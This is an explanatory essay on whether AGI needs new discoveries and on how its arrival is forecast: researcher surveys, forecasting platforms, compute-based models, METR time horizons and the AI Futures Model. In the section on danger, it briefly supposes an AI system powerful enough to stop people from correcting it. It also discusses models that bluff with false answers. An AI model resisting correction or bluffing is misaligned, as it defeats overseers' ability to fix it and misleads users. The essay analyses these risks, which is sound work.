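Ilya Sutskever co-founded OpenAI, was its chief scientist, and now runs a rival company called Safe Superintelligence. In Patel's November 2025 interview *Ilya Sutskever*, he described the powerful AI of the future as "systems that don't exist, that we don't know how to build". He expected current methods to "go some distance and then peter out", and thought that using 100 times as much computing power would help but not transform everything.

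Sutskever says the problem is that models are much worse than people at applying what they learn to new situations. He compares a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique with one who practises for 100 hours and also does very well. The second student will probably have the better career, and Sutskever thinks today's models are like the first, but more extreme. That would explain why a model can do brilliantly on a test, yet introduce a second bug when it fixes the first, then bring back the first when it fixes the second.

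Patel asked how anyone might build a machine that learns as people do. Sutskever said he had many opinions about this but declined to share them because "not all machine learning ideas are discussed freely". Outsiders therefore can't tell whether SSI has a promising idea or only hopes to find one. SSI was raising money at a $32 billion valuation while doing only research. That price makes sense only if the bigger companies are missing something, so Sutskever has a financial interest in saying that they are.

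But Sutskever thinks the problem can be solved. He takes people's ability to learn from little data as proof, though he cautions that neurons may do more computing than scientists think. He expects a machine that learns as well as a person within 5 to 20 years.

The most quoted evidence of what other researchers think is a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society. Its report on the future of the field found that 76% of respondents considered it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that "scaling up current AI approaches" would produce AGI (AAAI, 2025). They could apparently also answer that they were not sure. Of the 475 people who took part, about a fifth were students, 67% worked mainly in universities and 19% worked in companies, so the people building the largest models were at most a small minority.

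TechSpot, a technology news site, reported the 76% as the view of all 475 respondents. It probably describes far fewer people, because respondents chose which topics to answer questions about. Just over 55% answered the questions on reasoning, 36% answered those for the chapter on public perceptions (AAAI, *AI Perception vs. Reality*, 2025), and 31% answered those on robots and other AI with a body. If the share for AGI was in that range, between about 150 and 260 people answered the AGI questions.

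The wording is also ambiguous. Reasoning models were still new in early 2025, so respondents who disagreed about whether they were a current approach or a new one would have been answering different questions. "Unlikely" could mean a 5% chance or a 40% chance. The results are also old, since AAAI published them in March 2025, before OpenAI released GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra.

The survey is still reasonable evidence that many academics expected AGI to need a further discovery. But the same report is more hopeful in places. In the chapter on AI with a body, for example, the panel wrote that researchers "may have some (or most?) of the building blocks" for an agent that performs at human level across a broad range of tasks in the physical world.

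Some researchers think the missing piece is symbolic AI, meaning programs that follow explicit rules, such as a chess engine or a proof checker. In the AAAI survey, roughly 160 people, or 61.8% of those who answered the questions on reasoning, thought symbolic techniques would have to make up at least half of what human-level reasoning requires. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* overstates this result by calling it a "strong consensus".

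Gary Marcus has long favoured combining neural networks with symbolic methods. In his 2022 essay "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall", he argued that networks trained on data would not be enough without symbols. Those networks have improved enormously since, contrary to the essay's title. But the best systems now write and run their own code and use proof checkers, which Marcus sees as vindication. It is partial vindication at most, because the companies got there mainly by training language models to use symbolic tools, and did not have to design a new kind of hybrid system.

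Yann LeCun thinks current AI lacks an understanding of the physical world. According to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026), he considers language models a dead end and left Meta to build "world models" at a new company, AMI Labs. These systems learn how the world works well enough to predict the results of an action. In an October talk in Seoul, LeCun said that any teenager can learn to drive with a few hours of practice, while nobody has built a car that can drive itself everywhere, according to the Chinese news report *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (凤凰网, 2026).

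Sutskever had already considered this example in the interview with Patel, and thought it weaker evidence than it seems. Eyesight evolved over hundreds of millions of years, and Sutskever remembers that at the age of five he could already recognise cars well enough for driving. So a teenager's few hours of driving practice follow a very long preparation. Mathematics and programming are better examples, because they are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them. People still learn them from far less material than models need, which suggests that people have a better general method of learning.

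LeCun accepts that language models are good at programming and mathematics, so they could be a dead end for robots and still speed up the AI research that produces their successors.

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a researcher who works on reducing the risk of extinction from AI, makes a more general argument. Tsvi, in *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a 2025 debate with another researcher, Abram Demski, reasons as follows:

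1. A very strong mind needs many ideas about how to learn and think.
2. Evolution found those ideas by trying out a vast number of brains over a very long time.
3. People have found only a few of them, and not very impressive ones.
4. What today's models can do is not strong evidence that they contain the rest. They do badly at truly new tasks and need too much data, and a person who knew everything they know could do far more with it.

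The third step may matter less than it seems, because training a model is also a search. Engineers supply a learning method, and the model picks up ways of solving problems that nobody wrote down. People might therefore need to find only a few ideas themselves and leave the rest to training. Roitblat (2025) argues the opposite in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, listing about twenty things people contribute to a language model, from the training data to the choice of problem, and only one the machine contributes, adjusting its parameters. But those adjustments turn a network that produces gibberish into one that can write a working program, so the number of items on each side is a poor measure of how much each contributes.

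### Reasons to think known methods may be enough

In his January 2025 blog post *Reflections*, Sam Altman made the much-quoted statement that OpenAI was "confident we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it" (Altman, 2025). He didn't explain how, and he also wrote that there is "still so much we don't know". He probably meant that OpenAI expected known methods, with improvements it could foresee, to be enough, not that it had a theory of intelligence or a complete design. Altman runs a company that has to raise enormous sums to use those methods, so his statement is no more disinterested than Sutskever's.

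One source of this confidence is *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), by Jared Kaplan, now at Anthropic, and colleagues. They measured a model's loss, which is the logarithm of its perplexity, so lower is better. They found that the loss is proportional to C^(−0.05), where C is the computing power used in training, as long as the model and the data grow too. Ten times as much computing power multiplies the loss by about 0.89, so a loss of 2 would fall to about 1.78. A hundred times as much would bring it down to about 1.59.

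Sutskever points out that companies loved this because it gave them a low-risk way to invest. They could estimate a model's loss before paying to train it. But they could not predict its abilities in the same way, since nobody has a formula for the loss at which a model can run a laboratory. So even if the law holds indefinitely, nobody can tell from it whether scaling leads to AGI.

In the debate with Benson-Tilsen, Demski first argued that it would be an odd coincidence if progress stopped around human level. GPT-1 wrote roughly like a primary-school child in 2018, and by 2024 the best models were roughly at the level of a graduate student. Benson-Tilsen replied that stopping there would be no coincidence, because the models learn from text that people wrote. Demski accepted this and gave a better argument, which is that OpenAI has already changed its training method twice, and each change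 raised the ceiling:

- A model that only imitates text can at best do what people are able to write down in large quantities.
- In 2022, OpenAI added training on people's ratings of the model's answers. The ceiling then became what people can recognise as a good answer, even if they couldn't have written it.
- In 2024, it added training on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as sums and programs. The model can then learn from its own successful attempts, including ones that no person could have made.

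The last change helps explain why models are so much better at mathematics than at work that takes months to judge. It also makes it harder to tell whether known methods are enough. If companies invent an important new method every two years, the methods known at any given time may always fall short of AGI, but progress could continue.

The results from 2026 fit Demski's account. METR calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that the loss of OpenAI's models on the company's own code had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown. Kaplan wrote in December that better algorithms had contributed more than computing power to recent growth in models' abilities. So Sutskever was right that companies would need new ideas and couldn't rely on scale. But a year after the interview,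 progress had sped up when one might have expected it to peter out. The companies keep most of the new ideas secret, so outsiders can't tell whether any is the kind of discovery Sutskever had in mind.

The lack of a theory is a weaker objection than it may seem. Human intelligence came from evolution, a process that involves no understanding, and inventors have often managed without a theory too. Thomas Newcomen's steam engine was pumping water out of a coal mine in 1712, but Sadi Carnot didn't publish the first real theory of such engines until 1824. Surgeons have used general anaesthetics since the 1840s, although scientists still can't fully explain how they work.

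But these examples are all successes, and people have forgotten most of the failures. Alchemists spent well over a thousand years trying to turn lead into gold. Hotter furnaces would never have helped, because heating a metal doesn't change its atomic nuclei, and the alchemists had no theory from which they could have worked this out. The record shows that people can build things they don't understand, but not that language models are more like steam engines than like alchemy. The best evidence on that is whether the models are acquiring the abilities that critics thought they would lack.

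### The abilities most often called missing

Critics have drawn up several lists of these abilities. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* names six, including continual learning, data efficiency and reliability, and claims that language models have made no progress on any of them. This claim was too strong when the paper appeared and is clearly wrong now, but some of the gaps remain.

#### Learning on the job

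A language model normally can't learn from its mistakes over a week of work, as an employee can, because training fixes its weights (the numbers that determine what it does) before anyone uses it. Scienceline notes that ChatGPT does not directly update its weights when a user tells it something.

Sutskever considers the ability to learn on the job very important. He says that, by the usual meaning of AGI, "a human being is not an AGI", because people start a job without most of the knowledge they need and pick it up as they go. So he imagines superintelligence as something like a brilliant 15-year-old who knows little but can learn to be a programmer or a doctor.

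In late 2026, companies get around the problem by having the system write down what it has learned and read its notes later. Notes may be enough for a task that takes an afternoon, but they are a poorer substitute for years of experience, much of which people can't put into words. A surgeon, for example, couldn't pass on twenty years of practice in a notebook. The ability to learn from experience is still mostly missing, but it matters less than it did when models forgot everything at the end of a conversation.

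#### Learning from few examples

In Scienceline, Millière gives the example of an image generator that could easily draw a pelican riding a bicycle. When researchers asked for a bicycle riding a pelican, it kept drawing the pelican on top. A seven-year-old girl who had never drawn a bicycle riding a pelican drew one immediately.

Large language models train on far more text than the number of words a child encounters. The BabyLM Challenge, a yearly research competition, limits models to 100 million words, roughly what a child hears and reads by early adolescence. Meta trained its Llama 3 models in 2024 on about 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), more than 100,000 times as much.

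Demski became less impressed by this gap after reading about the BabyLM results. By changing the design slightly and training repeatedly on the same text, researchers got models trained on as much language as a child encounters to about the level of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. This suggests that big companies use so much data partly because they have it. But a 12-year-old can do much more than GPT-2, which could barely stay on topic for a page.

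Models also learn within a task from what they have just seen, and they can do this very efficiently, as Astra did in the ARC-AGI-3 games. So in late 2026 models still need far more data than people to acquire general knowledge, but the best can then learn some new things from a handful of examples.

#### Reliability

Models have become much more reliable, but they still sometimes get easy things wrong, and these mistakes add up over a long job. They also hallucinate, meaning they present false statements as fact. In Scienceline, David Krueger, who runs an organisation called Evitable, gives this as one reason not to call current systems AGI.

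Demski thinks that much of this comes from how companies train their models. Companies reward models for giving people what they ask for, and admitting ignorance doesn't do that. If so, models trained differently should bluff at very different rates, and they do. Artificial Analysis, a testing firm, measures how often a model guesses when it can't answer a factual question correctly. It gave a rate of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) and, a few weeks later, 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. A gap this large between two leading models would be surprising if guessing were unavoidable in language models. But a model that admits ignorance still doesn't know the answer, so reducing bluffing deals with only part of the problem.

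#### Original ideas

Roitblat argues that current models can't solve "insight problems" unless someone has already published the answer. One such problem asks whether 31 dominoes, each the size of two squares, can cover the remaining 62 squares of a chessboard that is missing two opposite corner squares. Trying every arrangement would take a person far too long. But opposite corners are the same colour, so 32 squares of one colour remain and only 30 of the other. Every domino covers one square of each colour, so 31 dominoes can't cover the board. The solution is easy for anyone who thinks of looking at the colours, but Roitblat doubts that a model could think of that by itself.

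Demski had a similar complaint in 2025. When asked to prove a new theorem, models would write a convincing proof with a basic error in it, usually that it assumed what it was supposed to prove. Newer models still made such errors, but they were harder to find.

On 18 October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. The result implies two other central conjectures in every dimension. One of them, the Kakeya conjecture, concerns how little room is needed to turn a needle, and mathematicians had settled it in three dimensions only the year before. OpenAI describes the proof in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026). By 19 October there was a version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and that check would have caught an error of the kind Demski described.

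Nobody had published this answer, so Roitblat's claim was wrong. That holds even if the proof drew on techniques that people invented, because most human proofs do too, and no expert had found a way to make those techniques work on this problem in 35 years.

The proof doesn't show whether models can come up with original questions or concepts. People had stated the conjecture precisely, and a computer could tell when the models had succeeded, so it was an ideal problem for a system trained on answers that computers can check. Benson-Tilsen is more interested in how a mind forms ideas. Children, for instance, work out what a chair is largely for themselves and then learn the word for it. The models did badly in the Epoch AI experiment described earlier, which came closer to testing this kind of originality because they had to decide for themselves what might make a better training method.

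In the comments on an earlier post, *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, someone asked what a language model would have to do to change Benson-Tilsen's mind. Benson-Tilsen replied that it would have to understand things deeply enough to find new analogies and to reshape its ideas in response to new facts. But Benson-Tilsen didn't expect to be persuaded by individual examples, because Benson-Tilsen understands this ability "at most pre-theoretically". The lack of a theory is therefore a problem for critics too, since without one they can't specify a test that a model without real originality would be sure to fail.

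### Does it follow that AGI is far off?

Suppose that critics are right and AGI needs a discovery that nobody has made. It might still arrive soon, because discoveries can come quickly.

In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a meeting that anyone who expected to get power from atoms was talking "moonshine". Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, read about the speech in The Times. Soon afterwards he realised that if an atom struck by one neutron released two, the reaction could keep itself going, but he didn't know which element would do this. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann split uranium in late 1938, and Enrico Fermi's nuclear reactor in Chicago started up four years later.

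Rutherford was right about the methods of 1933, which used far more energy to fire particles at atoms than they got back, and scaling them up would not have fixed that. But a reactor was working only nine years after he called the idea of atomic power "moonshine".

Wilbur Wright was wrong by even more about a machine he was building himself. In the summer of 1901, the Wright brothers' new glider produced only about a third of the lift they had calculated. Wilbur later recalled telling Orville that people would not fly for fifty years. That autumn the brothers built a small wind tunnel and used it to test up to 200 wing shapes. They flew in December 1903.

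Fusion power is the opposite case. In 1955 Homi Bhabha, the physicist presiding over a United Nations conference on atomic energy, predicted that people would learn to control fusion within two decades. Physicists already understood the reactions that power the sun, and engineers had set off a hydrogen bomb. In 2022, an American laboratory got 3.15 megajoules of energy from a fusion reaction, more than the 2.05 megajoules its lasers had delivered to the fuel. But the lasers used about 300 megajoules of electricity, and no fusion power station supplies homes yet.

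Nuclear power arrived within a decade of an eminent expert dismissing it, at a time when nobody knew how to build a reactor. Fusion has taken more than seventy years, although people had a good theory of it from the start. These cases suggest that how much people understand at the outset is a poor guide to how long the work will take. The speed and cost of experiments seem to matter more. The Wrights could test a wing in minutes with a wooden box and a fan. The international fusion project ITER began in 2006, and its machine is still unfinished.

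Training the largest AI models takes months and a great deal of money, but people can test new ideas much more cheaply. Sutskever points out that AlexNet, the 2012 program that set off the current boom, ran on two graphics chips. The experiments in the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, each used at most 64 chips. If someone found the missing idea tomorrow, companies could try it at full scale in data centres they already own. The first GPT model came out in 2018, when few people outside the field had heard of transformers, and seven years later language models reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

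None of this shows that the missing idea will come soon. Writers repeat failed predictions of impossibility more often than the many correct ones because the failures make good stories, and we can't get a probability from four or five anecdotes. But anyone who is confident that AGI is decades away needs a reason beyond the fact that nobody knows how to build it. The philosopher Karl Popper argued that nobody can predict the future growth of knowledge, which would count against a confident prediction that AGI is at least fifty years away as much as one that it will arrive next year.

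### Does it follow that AI is not dangerous?

Roitblat argues that current models are "too basic and too dependent on human intervention" to pose the risks that governments fear. LeCun, who thinks language models are a dead end, has "zero concerns" about human extinction, according to Forlini (2026) in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*.

Even if AGI is a long way off, this argument covers only the dangers that require AGI, and the hacking incident at the UK AI Security Institute did not require it. Roitblat accepts that AI can do harm, but expects the harm to come from stupid machines and from people who trust them too much. That danger is real, because a company that uses an unreliable system to run something important could cause a disaster without superintelligence.

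Not understanding a system can also make it more dangerous. American steamboats used steam engines for decades before engineers had good rules for making boilers safe. The engines worked well enough to sell, but their builders couldn't reliably predict when one would fail, and the boilers often exploded. In 1865 an explosion on the Sultana, a badly overloaded boat on the Mississippi, killed more than 1,100 people.

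The AAAI panel wrote that current methods of getting AI systems to do what people want "tend to be extremely brittle", and questioned whether any of them is the right way to proceed. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who worked on the panel's report, complained to New Scientist that companies had invested vast sums in scaling without a comparable effort to understand what was going on, according to TechSpot. He has also warned for years that people could lose control of AI. Someone can doubt that scaling will lead to AGI and still be very worried about what happens if another approach does.

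Demski distinguishes making AI more capable from making it safe. Researchers can make a model more capable by trial and error, without understanding why the successful attempt worked, because they can try again after each failure. But if a system is powerful enough to stop people from correcting it, they might not get another chance after the first serious failure of its safety measures. So the lack of a theory may not delay AGI much, but it could make AGI much more dangerous.

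Patel gave the best reply to this in the interview with Sutskever. Aeroplanes and the Linux operating system became safe mainly because people used them, noticed what went wrong and fixed it, and Patel sees no reason why AI should be different. Sutskever has come to agree that companies should release powerful AI gradually, partly because people find it hard to imagine before they see it. This approach works while failures are small enough to recover from. After a fatal air crash, for example, investigators can still find the cause and ground the other planes.

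If AGI needs a new discovery, there may be more time to prepare for it, but the preparations may be less useful. Companies have spent years learning how to test language models, train them to refuse harmful requests and read their written reasoning for signs of trouble. Some of that knowledge might not apply to LeCun's world models or to whatever SSI is building. And if systems based on the new discovery could run in existing data centres, safety researchers might have very little time to study them before they became powerful.

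Sutskever suggests that if models don't reliably learn human values, this may be another example of their general weakness at applying what they have learned to new situations. On this view, a discovery that fixed the weakness would make AI much more capable and might also make it easier to teach AI what people care about. But a system can understand what people want without being motivated to do it, just as a con artist can understand his victims without wanting to help them.

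## By what methods is its arrival predicted?

No theory of intelligence lets anyone calculate when AGI will arrive, so forecasters use indirect evidence. They survey AI researchers, collect predictions on public websites, estimate how much computing power AGI would need, or extend trends in what AI systems can do. In early 2026 these methods disagreed by about a decade. Sarma and colleagues report that forecasting platforms and models based on computing power pointed to the 2030s, while the main survey of researchers pointed to 2047.

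### Expert surveys

Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023 and published the results in a journal two years later. In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues still treated this as the most recent large survey of its kind. Respondents answered seven months after GPT-4's release, before they had seen a reasoning model.

Some respondents estimated the probability that machines would reach a milestone within each of a few periods, and others estimated how many years it would take for the probability to reach each of a few levels, such as 50%. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth probability curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The headline date is the year in which the average curve crosses 50%.

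Asking people for a date and asking them for a probability should produce the same curve, but the answers differ. Someone asked when the milestone will have a 50% chance of having arrived may say in 20 years, then give a much lower figure when asked how likely it is within 20 years. According to Sarma and colleagues, framing can shift the estimate by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same.

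Changing the definition shifts the forecasts far more. Respondents gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which covers every task, a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. For full automation of labour, which covers every occupation, the dates were 2037 and 2116. But occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation, and the two 50% dates should not be 69 years apart.

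The predicted delay before full automation is more likely to reflect what the questions bring to mind than the time needed for deployment. "Task" suggests something like translating a page or folding a shirt, while the people who answered about full automation had first considered particular occupations, including surgeon and one they expected to be among the last automated. Sarma and colleagues describe full automation as needing deployment in the economy as well as ability, but the survey told respondents to consider whether machines could do the work and ignore whether anyone would adopt them.

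The gap matters because both dates circulate as expert opinion. A government planning for 2047 would expect machines to overtake today's schoolchildren mid-career, while one planning for 2116 could leave the problem to those children's grandchildren. The gap also undermines the main assumption behind any such survey, that respondents already have a forecast. Many seem to make one up when asked, and the wording of the question influences their answer. The 10% dates are somewhat more stable, at only 10 years apart, and people worried about danger have the most reason to look at them.

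### Forecasting platforms

On a forecasting platform such as Metaculus, anyone can enter a probability for each possible date and change it when news arrives. The site combines the forecasts, giving more weight to recent ones, and eventually scores each forecaster by how much probability they put on what happened. Unlike survey respondents, these forecasters have a reason to keep their answers up to date.

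To score anyone, the site needs terms that a stranger could apply. Metaculus's main question about AGI asks when somebody will announce a single system that can do all of the following:

- pass a two-hour Turing test in which the judges try hard to catch it out and can send text, images and audio
- assemble a detailed model of a Ferrari from written instructions, given suitable robotic hardware
- average at least 90% on a well-known set of exam questions in many subjects, with at least 75% in each
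- solve at least 90% of a set of programming problems of the kind that companies use in job interviews

An easier question, about "weakly general" AI, instead uses a simpler Turing test, a reading comprehension test, a school mathematics exam and an old Atari game. Sarma and colleagues report that forecasts on such questions moved from about 50 years away to about 5, counting from 2025, even when the questions include robotics.

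The weakest assumption here is that the questions' terms are a good substitute for AGI. A system that could automate AI research but couldn't assemble a model car would not count, though it might already have set off an intelligence explosion. The easier question includes a mathematics exam and allows fewer than ten past papers in the system's training data. A model that has read much of the internet has probably seen more than that, so a strict judge could reject one that proves new theorems. Forecasters may therefore change their dates because of new expectations about AI or about how strictly the judge will apply the terms.

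On prediction markets, people buy shares that pay $1 if an event happens by a certain date. Readers usually take a price of 30 cents to mean a 30% chance, but this doesn't work well for distant dates. At an interest rate of 5%, a share certain to pay $1 in ten years would be worth about 61 cents today. People who expect AGI to cause a catastrophe also have little reason to bet on its arrival, since they might not live to collect.

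The methods for predicting when human-level general intelligence will arrive are not very independent. People who forecast on platforms read the surveys, the models and the charts of AI progress, so a flawed popular chart can mislead all of them at once. This weakens Sarma and colleagues' argument that the move towards earlier dates is a stronger signal because it appears in several independent methods.

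### Models based on computing power

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, set the pattern for many later models. Cotra asked how many operations it would take to train a system that could transform the economy, using the methods of 2020, and took possible answers from biology. A human brain may perform about 10^15 operations a second, and 32 years is about 10^9 seconds. Multiplying these gives the low estimate of 10^24 operations, roughly the computing a brain does while a person grows up. The high estimate, 10^41, was a guess at the computing done by all nervous systems over all of evolution.

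Cotra added several estimates in between, gave each a weight, and combined them with forecasts of chip prices, spending and the efficiency of algorithms. The result was a probability for each year, with a median of around 2050.

The lowest and highest estimates differ by a factor of 10^17. These forecasting models convert that gap into years using effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Going from the lowest estimate to the highest would take 17 years if effective compute grew tenfold every year, and 36 years if it grew threefold. The largest AI models had passed 10^24 training operations by 2022 without transforming the economy, so the lowest estimate was too low, but that rules out very little of the range.

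Later modellers had better data on growth. *Algorithmic progress in language models*, by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, used more than 200 test results from 2012 to 2023 to measure how quickly algorithms were improving. They estimated that the computing power needed for a given performance halved about every 8 months, with a 90% confidence interval of about 2 to 22 months. If it halves every 8 months, algorithms become a thousand times more efficient in less than 7 years. The same gain would take less than 2 years at the low end of the interval and about 18 years at the high end.

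It is also unclear whether past gains will continue, because much of the improvement may have come from better training data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained models using different combinations of published model designs and public datasets, with one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025. Newer data made training 12 times more efficient, while newer designs made it 3.7 times more efficient. The models were tiny, trained with at most 10^19 operations, so the proportions could differ in models trained with ten million times as many. But if they are similar, the growth rate in these forecasts depends on whether companies can keep finding or making better data.

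Even with perfect figures for growth, a modeller would still have to estimate what a given amount of effective compute can do. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* guesses that a tenfold increase improves a system by about 1.2 standard deviations on the scale of people in a profession. A system as good as the median lawyer would then be better than about 88% of lawyers after one tenfold increase and 99% after two. The essay says this figure has "huge error bars". If the true value were half as large, the system would need two tenfold increases to reach 88%. This conversion from compute to ability is the weakest assumption in such models, and nobody can check it until the systems exist.

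### Extrapolating the time horizon

Another method measures what AI systems can do and extends the trend. The most widely used measure is METR's time horizon, which is the length of task that a system completes with a stated success rate, where length means how long the task takes a skilled person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure:

1. METR pays experienced programmers and other specialists to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed.
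2. The AI system attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits a curve that shows how the system's chance of success falls as tasks get longer.
4. The 50% horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The horizon measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long a system can run. When AI systems can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people do.

A model's time horizon depends heavily on the success rate required. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Its reported 80% horizon was only about 70 minutes. A curve through those two points implies that the odds of success fall by about a third each time a task doubles in length. Extended to shorter tasks, the same curve would put the model's 99% horizon at about 20 seconds. An employer might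 well want 99% reliability, but METR doesn't report 99% horizons because measuring them accurately would take many more very short tasks.

#### Working out a date

If the horizon keeps doubling at a steady rate, the time it takes to grow from *H* to a target *T* is *d* × log₂(*T*/*H*), where *d* is the doubling time and log₂(*T*/*H*) is the number of doublings needed. Growing from 12 hours to a working month (about 167 hours) takes 3.8 doublings, which is about 15 months if each doubling takes 4 months and 27 if each takes 7. In the table, the first figure in each range assumes 4 months and the second assumes 7.

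| Starting horizon | Time to a working month (167 hours) | Time to a working year (2,000 hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 12 hours (Claude Opus 4.6, 50% success) | 15 to 27 months | 30 to 52 months |
| 16 hours (the most METR's 2026 tasks could reliably measure, 50% success) | 14 to 24 months | 28 to 49 months |
| 70 minutes (Claude Opus 4.6, 80% success) | 29 to 50 months | 43 to 75 months |

Counting from February 2026, Opus 4.6's successors would reach 50% success on tasks that take a person a working year sometime between mid-2028 and mid-2030. They would reach 80% success between autumn 2029 and spring 2032.

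The doubling time depends on where the trend line starts. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives 196 days for the whole period since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Growing from 16 hours to a working year would take 45 months at the slowest of those rates and 20 months at the fastest. Epoch AI dates a 40% acceleration in METR's horizon to October 2024, around the time reasoning models appeared. A later start date makes sense if the faster pace will last, but the whole period is a better guide if reasoning gave AI only a temporary boost.

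#### How good the measurements are

METR's estimates are rough, especially for the best models. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. At 4 months per doubling, using one end of that interval instead of the other moves the forecast date by about 15 months. Of the 31 tasks that METR thought would take a person eight hours or more, it had timed people on only five and estimated the times for the rest.

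*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) redid the analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But if METR's human times were systematically wrong by as much as individual people differ from one another, every horizon could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That would move a forecast by about 5 to 8 months, less than switching from a 50% success rate to 80% would.

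Forecasts that project a steady doubling time also assume that all doublings are equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that for AI systems, tasks that take people 2 minutes are nearly as hard as tasks that take 30. So a model's time horizon could grow from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the early progress on METR's chart was therefore easier than it looked, which is a reason to be cautious about extrapolating from it.

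By the middle of 2026, the test was becoming too easy for the models. In June, METR (2026) tried Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not find an upper limit to what the model could do. Based partly on information from Anthropic, METR judged the result roughly in line with the trend. It also thought Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks.

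METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models kept improving exponentially at some tasks but did worse on tasks that required judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, its staff considered none of them useful.

The weakest assumption in the method is that a long horizon on METR's tasks means an AI can do long jobs. METR itself rejects the idea that an AI with an 8-hour horizon could replace people who work 8-hour days. Its tasks, unlike most jobs, have clear instructions and results that a computer can check. The horizon is also based on how long the tasks take someone new to the project, like a contractor in the first week, who would be much slower than a colleague who knows the code.

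Nobody knows which time horizon would amount to AGI, either. A person who can manage a one-year project can often manage a five-year one, so a system that matched people at everything might have no longest task. METR (2026) describes a similar problem with an "expenditure horizon", which compares what people and AI agents achieve for the same money. Agents currently do better than people on small budgets but worse on large ones, so the two are equal at some budget in between. Once agents do better at every budget, that point disappears. Both measures would therefore stop working at about the time AGI arrived.

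### The AI Futures Model

All of these extrapolations assume that progress continues at its present rate. If AI speeds up AI research, it won't. The AI Futures Project built its model to include that feedback, and its calculation is a loop:

1. More effective compute produces more capable AI.
2. More capable AI writes code faster and, later, gets better at choosing which experiments to run, which the forecasters call research taste.
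3. Both speed up the search for more efficient algorithms.
4. More efficient algorithms raise effective compute, and the loop repeats.

The computer runs this loop many times with different values for the uncertain numbers and outputs a probability for each date. In August 2026 the forecasters added a delay, because a company has to train a new model before it benefits from a better algorithm. The delay made very fast intelligence explosions less likely.

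The model still needs an estimate of how much effective compute is enough to automate programming. Its milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. The original version estimated the compute needed by extending METR's trend until the horizon was long enough. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) says this approach has "huge weaknesses". The forecasters don't know which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does.

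They now prefer to extrapolate "coding uplift", which is how many times faster programmers work with AI. A value of 1 means AI makes no difference, so they assume that the uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Daniel Kokotajlo estimates that AI currently doubles programmers' speed, that the uplift minus 1 doubles every 5 months, and that an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. The uplift minus 1 must then rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. Counting from August 2026, the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028.

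Each of those numbers is a judgement. Anthropic's staff put their own uplift at about 4 in April 2026, while a METR study found 1.04 to 1.2. METR considered its result too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Starting from 1.2 instead of 2 would delay the date by about a year. Kokotajlo chose a doubling time of 5 months partly because he deferred to two other researchers who thought growth was slower. Lifland and colleagues derive a doubling time of 3.5 months from surveys of Anthropic's staff, which would move the date to November 2027.

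The forecasters also combine coding uplift with METR's horizon and the revenue of AI companies, and each forecaster decides how much weight to give each method. The three methods gave similar dates, which the forecasters found mildly encouraging, but their overall forecasts in August differed by more than two years. The median date for an Automated Coder was November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Brendan Halstead and January 2030 for Eli Lifland. Lifland gave a 10% chance that it would arrive after October 2070. All these dates assume that companies go as fast as they technically can.

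Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, had been equally open about the judgement involved in the earlier version. Kokotajlo reduced the 80% horizon required for an Automated Coder from three years to one "due to the impressiveness of Opus 4.6", and cut the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. In a simple extrapolation from a 70-minute horizon, those two changes would shorten the wait from about 68 months to 43. Outsiders who disagree with these choices can put their own numbers into the public version of the model.

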